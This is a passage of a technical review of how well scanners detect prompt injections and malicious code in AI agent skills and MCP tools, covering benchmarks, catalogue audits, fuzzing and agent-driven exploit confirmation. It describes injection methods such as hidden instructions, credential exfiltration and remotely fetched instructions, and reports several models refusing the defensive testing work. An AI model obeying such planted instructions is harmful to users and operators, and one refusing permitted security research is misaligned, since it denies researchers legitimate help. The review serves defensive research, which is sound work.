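With Sonnet 5, Skill Scanner flagged all 165 items, so it would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only flags. It located the injection in 130 or 131 of them. Many of its 673 findings were about broad issues such as incomplete metadata or a missing list of permitted tools. An operator who fixed only what the scanner reported would have left the injection in place in about 35 skills.

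Using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the scanners' model cost less than using Sonnet 5 but usually reduced detections. With DeepSeek, the authors' scanner localised 325 of the 345 injections (94%), and SkillSpector localised 286 or 287 (83%). But Skill Scanner localised slightly more of the Skill-Inject set with DeepSeek than with Sonnet 5. Overall rates also don't show which kinds of injection a scanner misses. With DeepSeek, the authors' scanner missed 5 of the 20 injections that exposed credentials but none of the 20 that sent data out.

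Scanning with Sonnet 5 cost about 8 cents per skill. At that rate, scanning 10,000 skills of similar length would cost roughly $800. DeepSeek's savings are less clear. On the generated set, DeepSeek cost $1.02, compared with $12.13 for Sonnet 5. On the Skill-Inject set, the paper reports that DeepSeek cost $2.50 in one experiment and $0.37 in another, although the two processed almost the same amount of text. Sonnet 5 could therefore have cost anywhere from six to forty times as much as DeepSeek on that set.

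The most capable model may be unusable for scanning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused the task because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the authors dropped it. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash failed on 26 of 165 skills, mostly by returning no usable output.

### How much the perfect score proves

The formula in the previous section gives a 95% upper limit of 0.9% on the miss rate for 345 detections without a miss. This assumes 345 independent defects, but the generated injections share 20 base skills, and the Skill-Inject ones come from 68 recipes applied to 33 skills. If injections from the same base skill or recipe always gave the same result, there would be only 88 independent cases, and the limit would be 3.3%. The appropriate limit is probably between these two values, and it applies only to attacks like these.

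The choice of base skills also favoured the authors' scanner. They ran it on 130 probably harmless skills and drew the 20 at random from those in which it found nothing. Any later finding was therefore likely to concern the injection. Skills with many legitimate but risky-looking commands, where an injection is easier to overlook, were less likely to be selected. The Skill-Inject set avoids this problem, but the authors had already used it to choose a model, so neither set was truly unseen by the time of the comparison. They picked Sonnet 5 because it had localised all 165 of the Skill-Inject injections.

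The scoring also differed, with the verifier judging the authors' scanner and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judging the rivals by matching their findings to the planted text. People checked 64 cases and agreed with the automated judgement in 52, or 81%. The sample deliberately included many doubtful cases, so the judge's overall accuracy may be higher. Ten of the 12 disagreements concerned AI-Infra-Guard, whose broad reports are hard to match to one sentence, and none concerned SkillSpector.

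SkillSpector's score matters most for the claim that the authors' scanner is the best. With Sonnet 5, SkillSpector localised 342 of the 345 injections, while the authors' scanner localised all 345. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same scanner a quarter of the time. This experiment therefore can't show which one detects injections better, though SkillSpector cost considerably more to run.

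The comparison also contained no harmless skills, so it gives no false positive rates. The authors checked only their own scanner for false alarms, using the 130 probably harmless skills. It flagged 45 of them (34.6%) and produced 87 findings. Three reviewers examined each finding, and a majority upheld 74 as real weaknesses, though none looked like a deliberate attack. Many of the rejected findings involved deletions directed by the user, calls to outside services or shared files, so these are good subjects for harmless controls.

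The paper compares this result with false positive rates of 42.4% for SkillSpector and 84.0% for Skill Scanner on harmless skills from another benchmark. Those rates count flagged skills, so the comparable figure is 34.6%, not the 14.9% of findings that reviewers rejected.

The results that don't involve the authors' own scanner are the most convincing. Adding a model to Skill Scanner raised its localisation on the Skill-Inject set from 0.6% to about 79%, a gap too large for any choice of base skills to explain. The difference between flagging and localising also appears in three scanners the authors had no reason to favour.

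### MalSkillBench and attacks that actually run

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers the third step of the procedure, checking that a planted defect has an effect. A program generated each malicious skill by hiding a known type of attack in a harmless skill. An agent then used the skill in an isolated container while monitoring software recorded files, processes and network connections. The skill entered the benchmark only if at least one expected harmful behaviour appeared. Candidates that failed were given up to three more attempts, and 3,214 of 3,757 eventually passed.

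Attacks in code passed 94.5% of the time and attacks in text 75.8%. The rate for text attacks fell to 62.5% when the text was hidden in comments or invisible characters. The attacks that failed resemble the mutants that behave like the original program, such as one made by deleting a redundant check. But those mutants never behave differently, whereas an injection that fails on one model may work on another, so an audit should still report it.

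Text attacks leave no trace in the system records, so GPT-5.4-mini checked them by judging the agent's reply. It accepted an injection whether the agent obeyed it or noticed and refused it. The benchmark may therefore contain too many injections that models easily recognise, which would inflate the scores of model-based scanners.

The complete benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills, including 703 real ones, and 4,000 popular skills that the authors treated as harmless.

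| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Text injections flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner, rules and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4-mini | 86.6% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but in the detailed results it scores 97.6% there, and the decline comes from the other scanners.

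False alarms are a bigger problem for the strongest scanner. In the earlier example of 10,000 tools with 20 malicious ones, it would raise about 2,300 false alarms while catching all or nearly all of the 20. But some of those alarms might be justified. Guo and colleagues treated popular skills as harmless because they had passed the marketplace's security screening, and reviewers in the SkillSecurer study confirmed weaknesses in skills that another benchmark had labelled normal.

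MalSkillBench also shows that testing only on real attacks found in public can overstate how well a detector works. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, flagged 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones. About 87% of those real skills delivered malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. Its high score on the real skills came from one common kind of attack and would fall if attackers changed their methods.

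### SkillTrustBench and the choice of model

SkillTrustBench, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, has 5,520 cases drawn from more than 62,000 marketplace skills. It labels each case normal, suspicious or malicious. The suspicious label is useful because reviewers often can't establish what an author intended, but the main score counts suspicious and malicious cases together.

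When it announced the benchmark, Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) warned that scanners' judgements shift when the underlying model changes. Yang and colleagues' results support this. They kept AI-Infra-Guard's instructions fixed and tried nine models on a public subset of 390 suspicious or malicious skills and 166 normal ones. The detection rate stayed between 94.9% and 99.7%, but the number of normal skills flagged ranged from 2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 31 with GPT-5.5. A team that tested only detection would have seen little difference between the models, even though some would give its reviewers far more false alarms to check.

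The ranking of the models is less reliable. Yang and colleagues give the top score to Claude Opus 4.6, but Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard* lists the same figures, to four decimal places, for DeepSeek v4 Flash, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong. The benchmark's makers are also scoring their own scanner. According to Mecca and colleagues, the data don't mark the exact malicious text, so nobody can use them to score localisation automatically.

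### Why the scores can't be ranked together

AI-Infra-Guard took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Test | Model in the scanner | Bad skills flagged | Injections localised | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillTrustBench subset | Nine models | 94.9–99.7% | Not measured | 1.2–18.7% |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 86.6% | Not measured | 15.5% |
| SkillSecurer, generated set | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 53.9–93.9% | Not measured |
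| SkillSecurer, Skill-Inject set | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% | Not measured |

Tests of the same scanner produced figures of 99.7% and 47.3%, but they used different models and perhaps different versions of the scanner, and they counted different things. The mix of attacks matters as much. Using rules alone, Cisco's scanner flagged 35.6% of MalSkillBench, where many attacks are in code, and 0.6% of the Skill-Inject set. Skill-Inject's own figures mostly describe how often agents obey injected instructions, so they shouldn't be ranked with scanner results.

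The studies' comparisons agree more than their scores do. In MalSkillBench and the SkillSecurer comparison, scanners that used only rules missed most injections written as ordinary instructions. Scanners that used a model found many more, but in MalSkillBench they also flagged 15% to 37% of popular skills. Changing the model changed the results in every study that tried it. The screening experiment in Skill-Inject and the rejected findings in SkillSecurer suggest that audits have particular trouble with actions that are risky in general but authorised in the specific case.

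### Building a test set and keeping part of it unseen

Published scores depend heavily on the test, so a team needs a test built from its own tools and policies. The final part of that test should contain sources, templates and authors that are absent from the practice part, because splitting the examples at random isn't enough. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 9,740 skills from 13 public sources, reports that trained detectors did well when a random sample of skills was held back, but much worse when whole sources were held back. The detectors flagged too many harmless skills of unfamiliar kinds.

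A team could start with clean copies of the tools and skills it already uses and write 120 families of defects, each based on a different idea. For MCP tools, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists useful places to plant them. Its attacks include a name that imitates another tool's, a description that promotes the tool over its rivals, an instruction inside a description, and an argument that asks for information the tool doesn't need. The benchmark measures whether agents fall for these attacks, so the team would have to add the harmless controls itself.

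Models can help write variants, but Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash all declined to generate injections for Mecca and colleagues. People should write at least some families anyway, because a set from a single model shares that model's patterns. Someone who didn't write the defects should confirm that each one is harmful under the team's policy and that its matched control is not.

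The team can then use 60 families to adjust the audit and set aside the other 60 for testing. If the audit localises the defect in one variant from each of the test families, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5%. To show that the false positive rate is below about 1%, the team needs 300 harmless controls with no false alarms, and these should also come from sources that it didn't use to adjust the audit.

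The people who adjust the audit should see only the totals, not the locked items or the individual results. Once they use a missed injection to improve the audit, its whole family belongs in the practice part, and the team has to write a new family to replace it. The locked items should also stay out of public repositories, where a scanner's supplier could write rules for them or they could end up in a future model's training data.

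## Description audits of publicly available skills and tools

Researchers who scan a public catalogue don't know how many bad items it contains. They can count the items an audit flags, have people check some of the flags, and compare several scanners, but none of this gives a miss rate. Suppose an audit flags 400 of 10,000 public skills and reviewers confirm 300 of them. The scan's results would be the same whether the other 9,600 skills include 20 bad ones, which would make the audit's detection rate 94%, or 900, which would make it 25%.

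To tell these cases apart, reviewers have to read some of the skills that the audit passed. If they read 300 at random and found nothing wrong, then by the formula for a clean run, the share of bad skills among the unflagged ones would be below about 1%. That is at most 96 skills, so the detection rate would be at least 76%. Most public scans don't include this step.

### Weaknesses in popular skills

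The SkillSecurer study ran its scanner on two collections of public skills. The scanner flagged 45 of the 130 supposedly harmless skills described in the previous section, and reviewers confirmed 74 of its 87 findings. They confirmed 32 of the 34 findings about identity and excessive privileges, but only 11 of the 17 about misuse of tools.

Mecca and colleagues then scanned 954 popular skills from skills.sh, a catalogue that mostly points to code hosted on GitHub. The scanner flagged 168 skills (17.6%) and produced 289 findings. Three reviewers examined 100 of these findings, and a majority confirmed 84. Most of the rejected findings depended on an attacker controlling some input or dependency, but nothing in the skill showed that an attacker did.

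The paper describes this result as latent vulnerabilities in more than 17% of the skills, but 17.6% is the share that the scanner flagged. Reviewers saw 100 findings, about a third of the total, and their result of 84 out of 100 gives a 95% range of roughly 75% to 91%. The true range is probably wider because the 100 findings came from only 55 skills.

The skills.sh site also publishes audits by three security companies. Of the same 954 skills, Snyk had flagged 326, Gen 68 and Socket 58. At least one of the three had flagged 378 skills. SkillSecurer flagged 104 of those, as well as 64 that none of the companies had flagged.

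Two broad rules account for most of Snyk's flags. Rule W011, which covers skills that read third-party content, flagged 263 skills, 169 of which had no other warning. Rule W012, which covers unverifiable external dependencies, flagged 116, including some that W011 also flagged. Without these two rules, Snyk would have flagged only 61 skills.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, by Snyk researchers Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), explains why Snyk issues such warnings. An attacker can post an injection on a forum and wait for a harmless skill to fetch it. A skill that downloads instructions each time it runs can pass a review and change its behaviour later. For example, a skill for the social network Moltbook regularly fetched new instructions, which would have let the site's operator take control of its users' agents. The researchers say that these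 warning categories flag exposure to risk, not malicious intent.

Mecca and colleagues call the skills.sh audits overly broad, but their reviewers checked only SkillSecurer's findings, so the comparison doesn't show how many of Snyk's warnings were wrong. A W011 warning on `read_report` would be accurate if strangers can write the reports. The operator couldn't remove the risk without removing the tool's purpose, but could use the warning to decide whether the agent should also be able to send email.

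### Malicious and vulnerable skills

A malicious skill is one whose author means to cause harm. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that somebody else could exploit, and its author may simply have been careless. Scans that count different things produce very different totals:

| Scan | Skills examined | Skills flagged | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mecca and colleagues | 954 | 168 (17.6%) | 84 of 100 sampled findings, as weaknesses |
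| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 at the critical level (13.4%) | 76 skills, as malicious |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 skills, as malicious |

The Snyk team didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so the 76 it confirmed as malicious are not the total number of malicious skills in its collection. The audit also found 1,467 skills with a security issue of some kind. In the title of its blog post about the audit, Snyk called these "1467 Malicious Payloads", which is about 19 times the number its researchers had confirmed.

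Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But the team found those skills by reviewing what its detectors had flagged, so a skill that every detector missed could not have been included in the test. The detectors also raised no critical alarms on the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. By the rule of three, zero alarms in 100 skills is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 3%.

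Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, set a stricter standard. They called a skill malicious only if it showed a harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or hiding functions from the user, and its code or instructions pointed to intentional abuse. They narrowed down the skills from two public registries in three stages:

1. Pattern rules and a language model searched all 98,380 skills and flagged 4,287.
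2. The researchers ran each flagged skill for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Monitoring software recorded suspicious behaviour in 762.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The registries removed all 157. One publisher had produced 85 of them from a template that imitated well-known brands, so the count is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

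The researchers treat the 157 confirmed malicious skills as a lower bound. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged 93.2% to be dormant malware, which would act only after a delay or under conditions that the container didn't meet. If that share held for all 4,130, the registries would have held about 4,000 malicious skills, including the 157. The total therefore depends largely on whether to count code that did no harm during a 60-second test.

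Even the larger number would leave out malicious skills among the 94,093 that the initial search did not flag. The researchers read a random sample of these to build a set of 150 harmless skills, but they replaced 12 that they disagreed on, which were the cases most likely to show what the search had missed. The pipeline's reported precision of 99.6% comes from a test on this set and 150 skills that the pipeline itself had confirmed as malicious.

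Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reached a much lower figure in *Context Matters* by using a language model to compare each skill with excerpts from its GitHub project. Of 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious. A skill that handles passwords looks less alarming in a password manager's project, although it may still handle them badly. An attacker could also write a project to match a malicious skill. Two people checked 18 of the projects and found them all harmless, but a sample that small is compatible with up to 15% being suspicious.

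Scans of MCP servers have found few poisoned descriptions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries, including duplicates, and found suspicious tool metadata on 18 listed servers. Most were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about vulnerable servers. Five had descriptions that contained instructions for the model to call other tools, apparently because their developers didn't know this could cause wrong calls. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a larger scan for many kinds of vulnerability, covered 90,200 tools on 10,121 servers. Manual checks confirmed 124 of 150 sampled findings (83%) but didn't measure how many vulnerabilities the scan missed.

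### Why scanners disagree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static analyser searches for risky patterns in code and text, and SkillSpector evaluates a skill's instructions and permissions. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one scanner and just 468 by all three.

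Two scanners can agree by chance, especially if both pass most skills. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)
        / (1 - chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The highest kappa between any two of these scanners was 0.082.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners inspect different things. Of the 206 skills that the registry's final review labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 labelled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. These labels can't be used to tell which scanner was right, because a language model assigned them after seeing the scanners' results. The study is also by employees of OpenClaw, which runs the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

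Scanners sometimes report the same problem under different names. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the reports of four scanners on 386 skills into common categories of attack method. In 79.9% of cases, only one scanner reported the method. But in a separate comparison, one scanner labeled a command that downloads and runs a program as a supply-chain attack, and another labeled it as data theft. Counting these as two findings would make the scanners look more complementary than they are. A team that combines reports should first match findings by the text or code they point to.

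Gao and colleagues also warn that several scanners can miss the same problems, so agreement that a skill is low-risk doesn't prove it safe. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested this with 180 skills from ClawHub, 100 of which had passed all three of the registry's scanners. Two reviewers judged the skills. After weighting the sample to match the pool it came from, Xiong and Zhang found that 24% of the skills that had passed all three scanners deserved a flag.

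Because this sample included unflagged skills, the researchers could also calculate detection rates. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills that reviewers would have flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. These rates apply to the pool of 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, not to the whole registry. A flag meant a specific concern that a person should review, a much lower bar than malice.

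### Repairs tested with a live agent

SkillSecurer also proposes a repair for each weakness. Reviewers read 75 complete repairs to confirmed findings in the popular skills and judged 65 effective. Mecca and colleagues then tested the repairs to five flagged skills by attacking each skill before and after the change. They used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with six models. They placed the attacks in material that the skills normally read, such as web pages and support tickets, and counted an attack as successful only if it left a verifiable effect in the test container.

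| Weakness in the skill | Models on which the attack worked before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Open access to a logged-in browser session | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Commands built from web content | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Running code from a contributor's proposed change | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Commands built from an unchecked parameter | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sending a session credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
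| Total | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The repair for the browser skill added an instruction to show a warning and wait for the user's consent. One model skipped this step and ran the script. The repair for the credential skill added a ban on forwarding the credential, but only in the troubleshooting section. Two models ran the script immediately after loading the skill, and neither mentioned the ban.

Both repairs relied on the agent reading and obeying an extra instruction. A repair is more dependable if it changes the command the agent runs in its normal work, or if code enforces the restriction. For `read_report`, a check in the server's code that blocks files outside the reports folder would be a stronger repair than a sentence in the description forbidding them, because the check would work whatever the model did.

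Repairs therefore need retesting with a live agent, and the choice of model matters. None of the five attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 5 even before the repairs, so testing only with that model would not have shown whether the repairs worked. Testing the skill with the unchecked parameter has the same problem on all six models. A tester should first show that the attack works on the original skill, then repeat it several times on the repaired one with each model the team uses. The tester should also run the skill's ordinary tasks, since a repair can stop an attack by breaking the skill.

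### Running a human review

Reviewers need written criteria before they see any cases. Xiong and Zhang's criteria required a specific concern, and access to something sensitive was not enough on its own. Reviewers could also answer that the evidence was insufficient, which kept unreadable files from counting as safe. A team interested in both malice and weakness should ask about each separately. It should also ask what an attacker would have to control, since Mecca and colleagues' reviewers rejected many findings on that point.

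At least two people should judge every case without seeing each other's answers. Xiong and Zhang also hid the scanners' results from the people judging. Reviewers in the SkillSecurer study judged findings the scanner had already written up, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Hiding the results is easiest when the sample mixes flagged and unflagged items.

After the independent round, the reviewers can discuss their disagreements, but they should keep the original answers. The reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study settled nine disputed skills only after obtaining more evidence, such as recordings of network traffic. The paper reports 94.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.89. With 762 skills, 94.5% agreement would mean about 42 disagreements, more than nine, so the percentage may refer to a smaller group. A report should state how many cases each agreement figure covers.

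It should also give the individual votes, because a majority can hide a lot of disagreement. In the sample of 100 findings from popular skills, the three reviewers were unanimous on 71, but they voted to confirm 83% of the time, so they would have been unanimous on about 58 by chance. Multi-rater kappa is only about 0.3 for this sample and about 0.2 for the 87 findings in the supposedly harmless skills.

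## Fuzzing tool inputs: how it is done and what laboratory tests found

Fuzzing tests what a tool's code does with the arguments it receives, including wrong, unusual and hostile ones, whereas a description audit examines the tool's stated behavior. Hostile arguments can come from a user, a web page or another tool's output. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) showed in six agent frameworks that an attacker could dictate a complete tool call by getting the model to repeat a piece of text. The paper concludes that a tool should treat every argument as untrusted, even one that fits its schema.

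### The procedure

The tester needs a copy of the server in an isolated environment and a written list of the tool's rules. The test then has eight steps:

1. Read the schema and the description. Note each argument's type, limits and meaning, and any rule that the schema can't express.
2. Generate valid, boundary and invalid arguments.
3. Mutate them, usually one argument at a time. If two arguments are wrong, the server may reject the first and never examine the second.
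4. Send each call straight to the server from a script, without a model.
5. Judge the outcome from the reply, the files the server opened, its network connections and its log.
6. Reset the state by restoring the files and restarting the server, so that one test can't affect the next.
7. Shrink any input that causes a failure by removing or simplifying parts of it for as long as the failure persists.
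8. Keep the shrunken input as a regression test, and run it whenever the code changes.

Suppose `read_report` opens a forbidden file when called with a 3,000-character path and a limit of 37 lines. Shrinking the input might show that the limit doesn't matter and that 20 characters of the path are enough to cause the failure. The developer then knows to look at the path check.

Keeping the input matters because a fuzzer may not find the same fault twice. Ananto and colleagues ran their fuzzer three times with identical settings and got 436, 428 and 427 candidate faults, but only 342 appeared in all three runs. A fault that doesn't appear in the next run may still be unrepaired.

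### Where the inputs come from

Schema-based generation reads the types and limits in the schema and generates values on either side of them. For `max_lines`, these are 0, 1, 500 and 501. A generator that picked 32-bit integers at random would need about a billion tries on average to hit one of the four. The technique is older than MCP. *MCPGuard* (2026), a study of MCP development kits, cites fuzzers for web services from 2019 and 2022. The technique is weaker for `path`, because the schema describes it only as a string and gives no limits to test.

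In property-based testing, the tester has to state a rule that must always hold, such as "the server never opens a file outside the reports folder". A library then generates inputs that might break the rule, and these can still come from the schema. When an input does break the rule, the library looks for a smaller one that also breaks it.

A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutates them further, which helps it get past several conditions in a row. Coverage can't reveal a missing folder check, because a missing check has no code to reach.

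A language model can read a tool's description and recognise that one string is a file path and another is a web address. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) uses a model to turn documentation into rules for each parameter, then compares those rules with the function's real signature. The fuzzer varies the inputs, reduces each failing input to a smaller one that still fails, and checks the failure against the documentation before reporting it.

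ToFu combines these methods. A model reads each tool's schema and description, selects from 74 prepared security checks and writes about 11 starting inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer then mutates the inputs for 60 seconds per tool without using the model, and the prepared checks judge the results. Ananto and colleagues removed one part at a time to measure its contribution:

| Version of ToFu | Candidate faults | Change |
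|---|---|---|
| Complete, average of three runs | 430 | |
| Without model-written starting inputs | 396 | −8% |
| Without the model's selection of checks | 311 | −28% |
| Without either | 293 | −32% |
| Without any starting inputs | 244 | −43% |

Nobody reviewed these candidates by hand, so some are false. The model contributed more by choosing what to check than by writing inputs. Without its selection, the number of reported path faults fell from about 100 to zero. Running all 74 checks on every tool was a poor substitute because it more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false, although it also exposed 13 real faults that the normal version had missed.

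Longer fuzzing runs helped less than better inputs. In the main evaluation, 60 seconds per tool found 231 of the 253 confirmed faults. The other 22 took about two to 70 minutes. Only 34 of the 273 servers received the longer runs, so the others may contain faults that the shorter runs missed. The Good-Turing estimate can help a tester decide when to stop.

### A complete test of `read_report`

The tester puts several files in the reports folder, including one of 600 lines, and a marker file containing a random string outside it. The server's settings contain a fake access key. After every call, the tester checks five things:

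- **Reply:** The server returns either the requested lines or a structured error, within a time limit.
- **No crash:** The server is still running and answers a valid call.
- **Marker file:** The server has not opened it. The operating system's file-access records can confirm this, as can a hook on the functions that open files.
- **Error text:** It contains no access key, marker string or internal file path.
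- **Log:** It has exactly one new record for the call, even if the server refused it.

| Input | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The 600-line file with a limit of 1 | One line |
| The 600-line file with a limit of 500 | Exactly 500 lines |
| A limit of 0 or 501 | Error, and no report opened |
| The word "ten" as the limit | Error, with no default value used instead |
| No `path` field | Error |
| A valid call with an extra field | Error, because the schema forbids extra fields |
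| A very long path | Error within the time limit |
| A file name with accents or non-Latin letters | The lines if the file exists, otherwise an error |
| A path with a line break or other control character | Error, and still only one log record |
| A path outside the folder, written in several ways | Error, and the marker file stays unopened |
| A shortcut inside the folder that leads to the marker file | Error, and the marker file stays unopened |

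The permitted calls are as important as the forbidden ones, because a server that refused everything would pass all the security tests. The file also needs to be long, since a call with a limit of 500 would return all of a ten-line file whether or not the server handled the limit correctly.

A test of the folder rule has to check the file-access records as well as the server's reply. The server might open the marker file, fail while reading it and return an error that looks like a proper refusal, but the records would still show that it had opened the file.

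### Why "no crash" misses security faults

If a developer forgets the folder check, the server reads the marker file and returns its contents in a normal reply, without crashing or reporting an error. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would count this as a pass.

None of the 253 faults that Ananto and colleagues confirmed required a crash. In one case, a tool for taking screenshots of web pages accepted the address of a file on the server's disk and returned a picture of the file. The address was valid under the schema, and only the word "webpage" in the description showed that the tool should have refused it. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) likewise reports that many confirmed faults produce well-formed replies.

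ToFu has two kinds of oracle. In Python servers, it monitors functions that open files, start programs or contact the network. It cannot monitor these functions in JavaScript servers, so it relies mainly on whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because a tool can accept a forbidden value and then ignore it. ToFu reported 508 candidates. Reviewers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left the 253.

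The faults also vary in seriousness. Of the 253, 115 involved tools that returned a caller's text without making it safe to display, which matters most if a browser later shows it. Another 58 let a caller forge log entries by inserting line breaks. These two types make up 68% of the total. Another 64 were path faults, 7 let a caller direct the server's network requests, and only 3 let a caller run system commands.

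An oracle can also flag correct behaviour as a fault. Agent-Hellboy's *MCP Server Fuzz Results & Fuzzer Testing Guide* describes tests of three servers with the developer's own open-source fuzzer. It lists 49 of 50 test calls to a chart server as vulnerabilities because they caused exceptions. But the same page praises the server for rejecting malformed inputs with detailed messages, so many of the 49 were probably correct refusals. This oracle would flag `read_report` for correctly refusing 501 lines, but would miss the fault if it opened the marker file.

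### Protocol messages and calls through an agent

The tests of `read_report` change only the arguments inside the `tools/call` message. Protocol fuzzing changes the message itself, for example by using a wrong version number or omitting a field. Padilla's scanner does this and reports servers that reply with internal details instead of a standard error code. Testers should run the two kinds of test separately because a server usually rejects a malformed message before the tool's code runs. Protocol fuzzing alone could therefore leave the folder rule untested, however many messages it sends.

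Whether a message is valid can also depend on earlier messages. In *Language-Based Protocol Testing*, Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2026) give the example of an email server that has to repeat the host name the client sent. To describe a protocol, they write a grammar that specifies which party sends each message, and add constraints that link the messages. The fuzzer uses the same constraints to generate messages and to check replies. They tested email and other internet protocols, but the method would suit MCP, where each reply has to carry the identifier of its request.

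A call made through an agent tests whether someone can get the model to send a harmful argument. The model may refuse to send the argument or may change it. In one case in *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the agent replaced a harmful value in a web address with an ordinary project number. The harmful value reached the server's file functions only in the fourth round of attempts, although the fault had been there all along. Calling the tool directly is therefore a better test of its validation. If a direct call reveals a fault, a test through the agent can show whether an attacker could reach it.

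### Confirming code flaws through an agent

VIPER-MCP first looks for suspicious code and then tries to make an agent trigger it:

1. CodeQL, a code-analysis program, traces data from tool arguments to functions that run commands, contact network addresses or open files.
2. A second analysis identifies the tool that contains each suspicious path.
3. A model writes four differently worded requests that should lead an agent to call that tool with a harmful value.
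4. An agent carries out the requests on a running server. Hooks on the risky functions record whether the value arrives.
5. A model scores each attempt, and the system revises either the wording or the value before trying again.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 harmless ones. Two security experts had independently checked each harmless server. The researchers compared the system with MCPSafetyScanner, which uses agents to probe servers without studying their code, and Cisco's MCP Scanner, which mainly judges tool descriptions and configuration. All three systems used GPT-5.4.

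| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

The 7.7% miss rate understates how often VIPER-MCP misses flaws, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public vulnerability records. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that the system doesn't cover, so all ten should be among those 63, a miss rate of about 16%. That would still be far better than the other two scanners' overall results, though neither of them traces data through code as VIPER-MCP does.

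Zero false alarms on 130 harmless servers gives an upper limit of 2.3% on the false positive rate. Ananto and colleagues later ran VIPER-MCP on their 273 servers. Its code analysis flagged 48, and its agent confirmed exploits on 11. Four of the 11 involved tools meant to run code or commands supplied by the caller. Sun and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of a vulnerability. If those four are false alarms, the rate across all 273 servers is 1.5%, which is compatible with the earlier result, but more than a third of the confirmed exploits are false alarms.

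The choice of model also had a large effect. VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 120 of the vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4, but on at most 88 in a comparison of five other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and scoring the requests, it succeeded on no more than two, because the model refused to help. A team could mistake such a result for evidence that its servers are secure, so it should first run the scanner on a server with a known flaw.

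Sun and colleagues also scanned 39,884 public code repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which have received public identifiers. They required each of these to have a visible effect, such as a file's contents appearing in the agent's answer, whereas evidence that the harmful value had reached the risky function was enough in the benchmark. Based on a random sample of 500, the scan took about 15 minutes per server.

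The 106 vulnerabilities aren't an estimate of how many exist, because VIPER-MCP covers only command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which a caller makes the server contact an address that should be off limits. It doesn't cover database injection, code injection, logic errors, authentication bypass or information disclosure. It also works only on Python, JavaScript and TypeScript servers that can start in an isolated environment.

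### Failures caused by poor documentation

A tool can validate its inputs correctly and still fail in use because its description leaves out a rule. In *ToolFuzz*, Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in 32 public tools from LangChain, a framework for building agents, and in 35 tools they wrote themselves.

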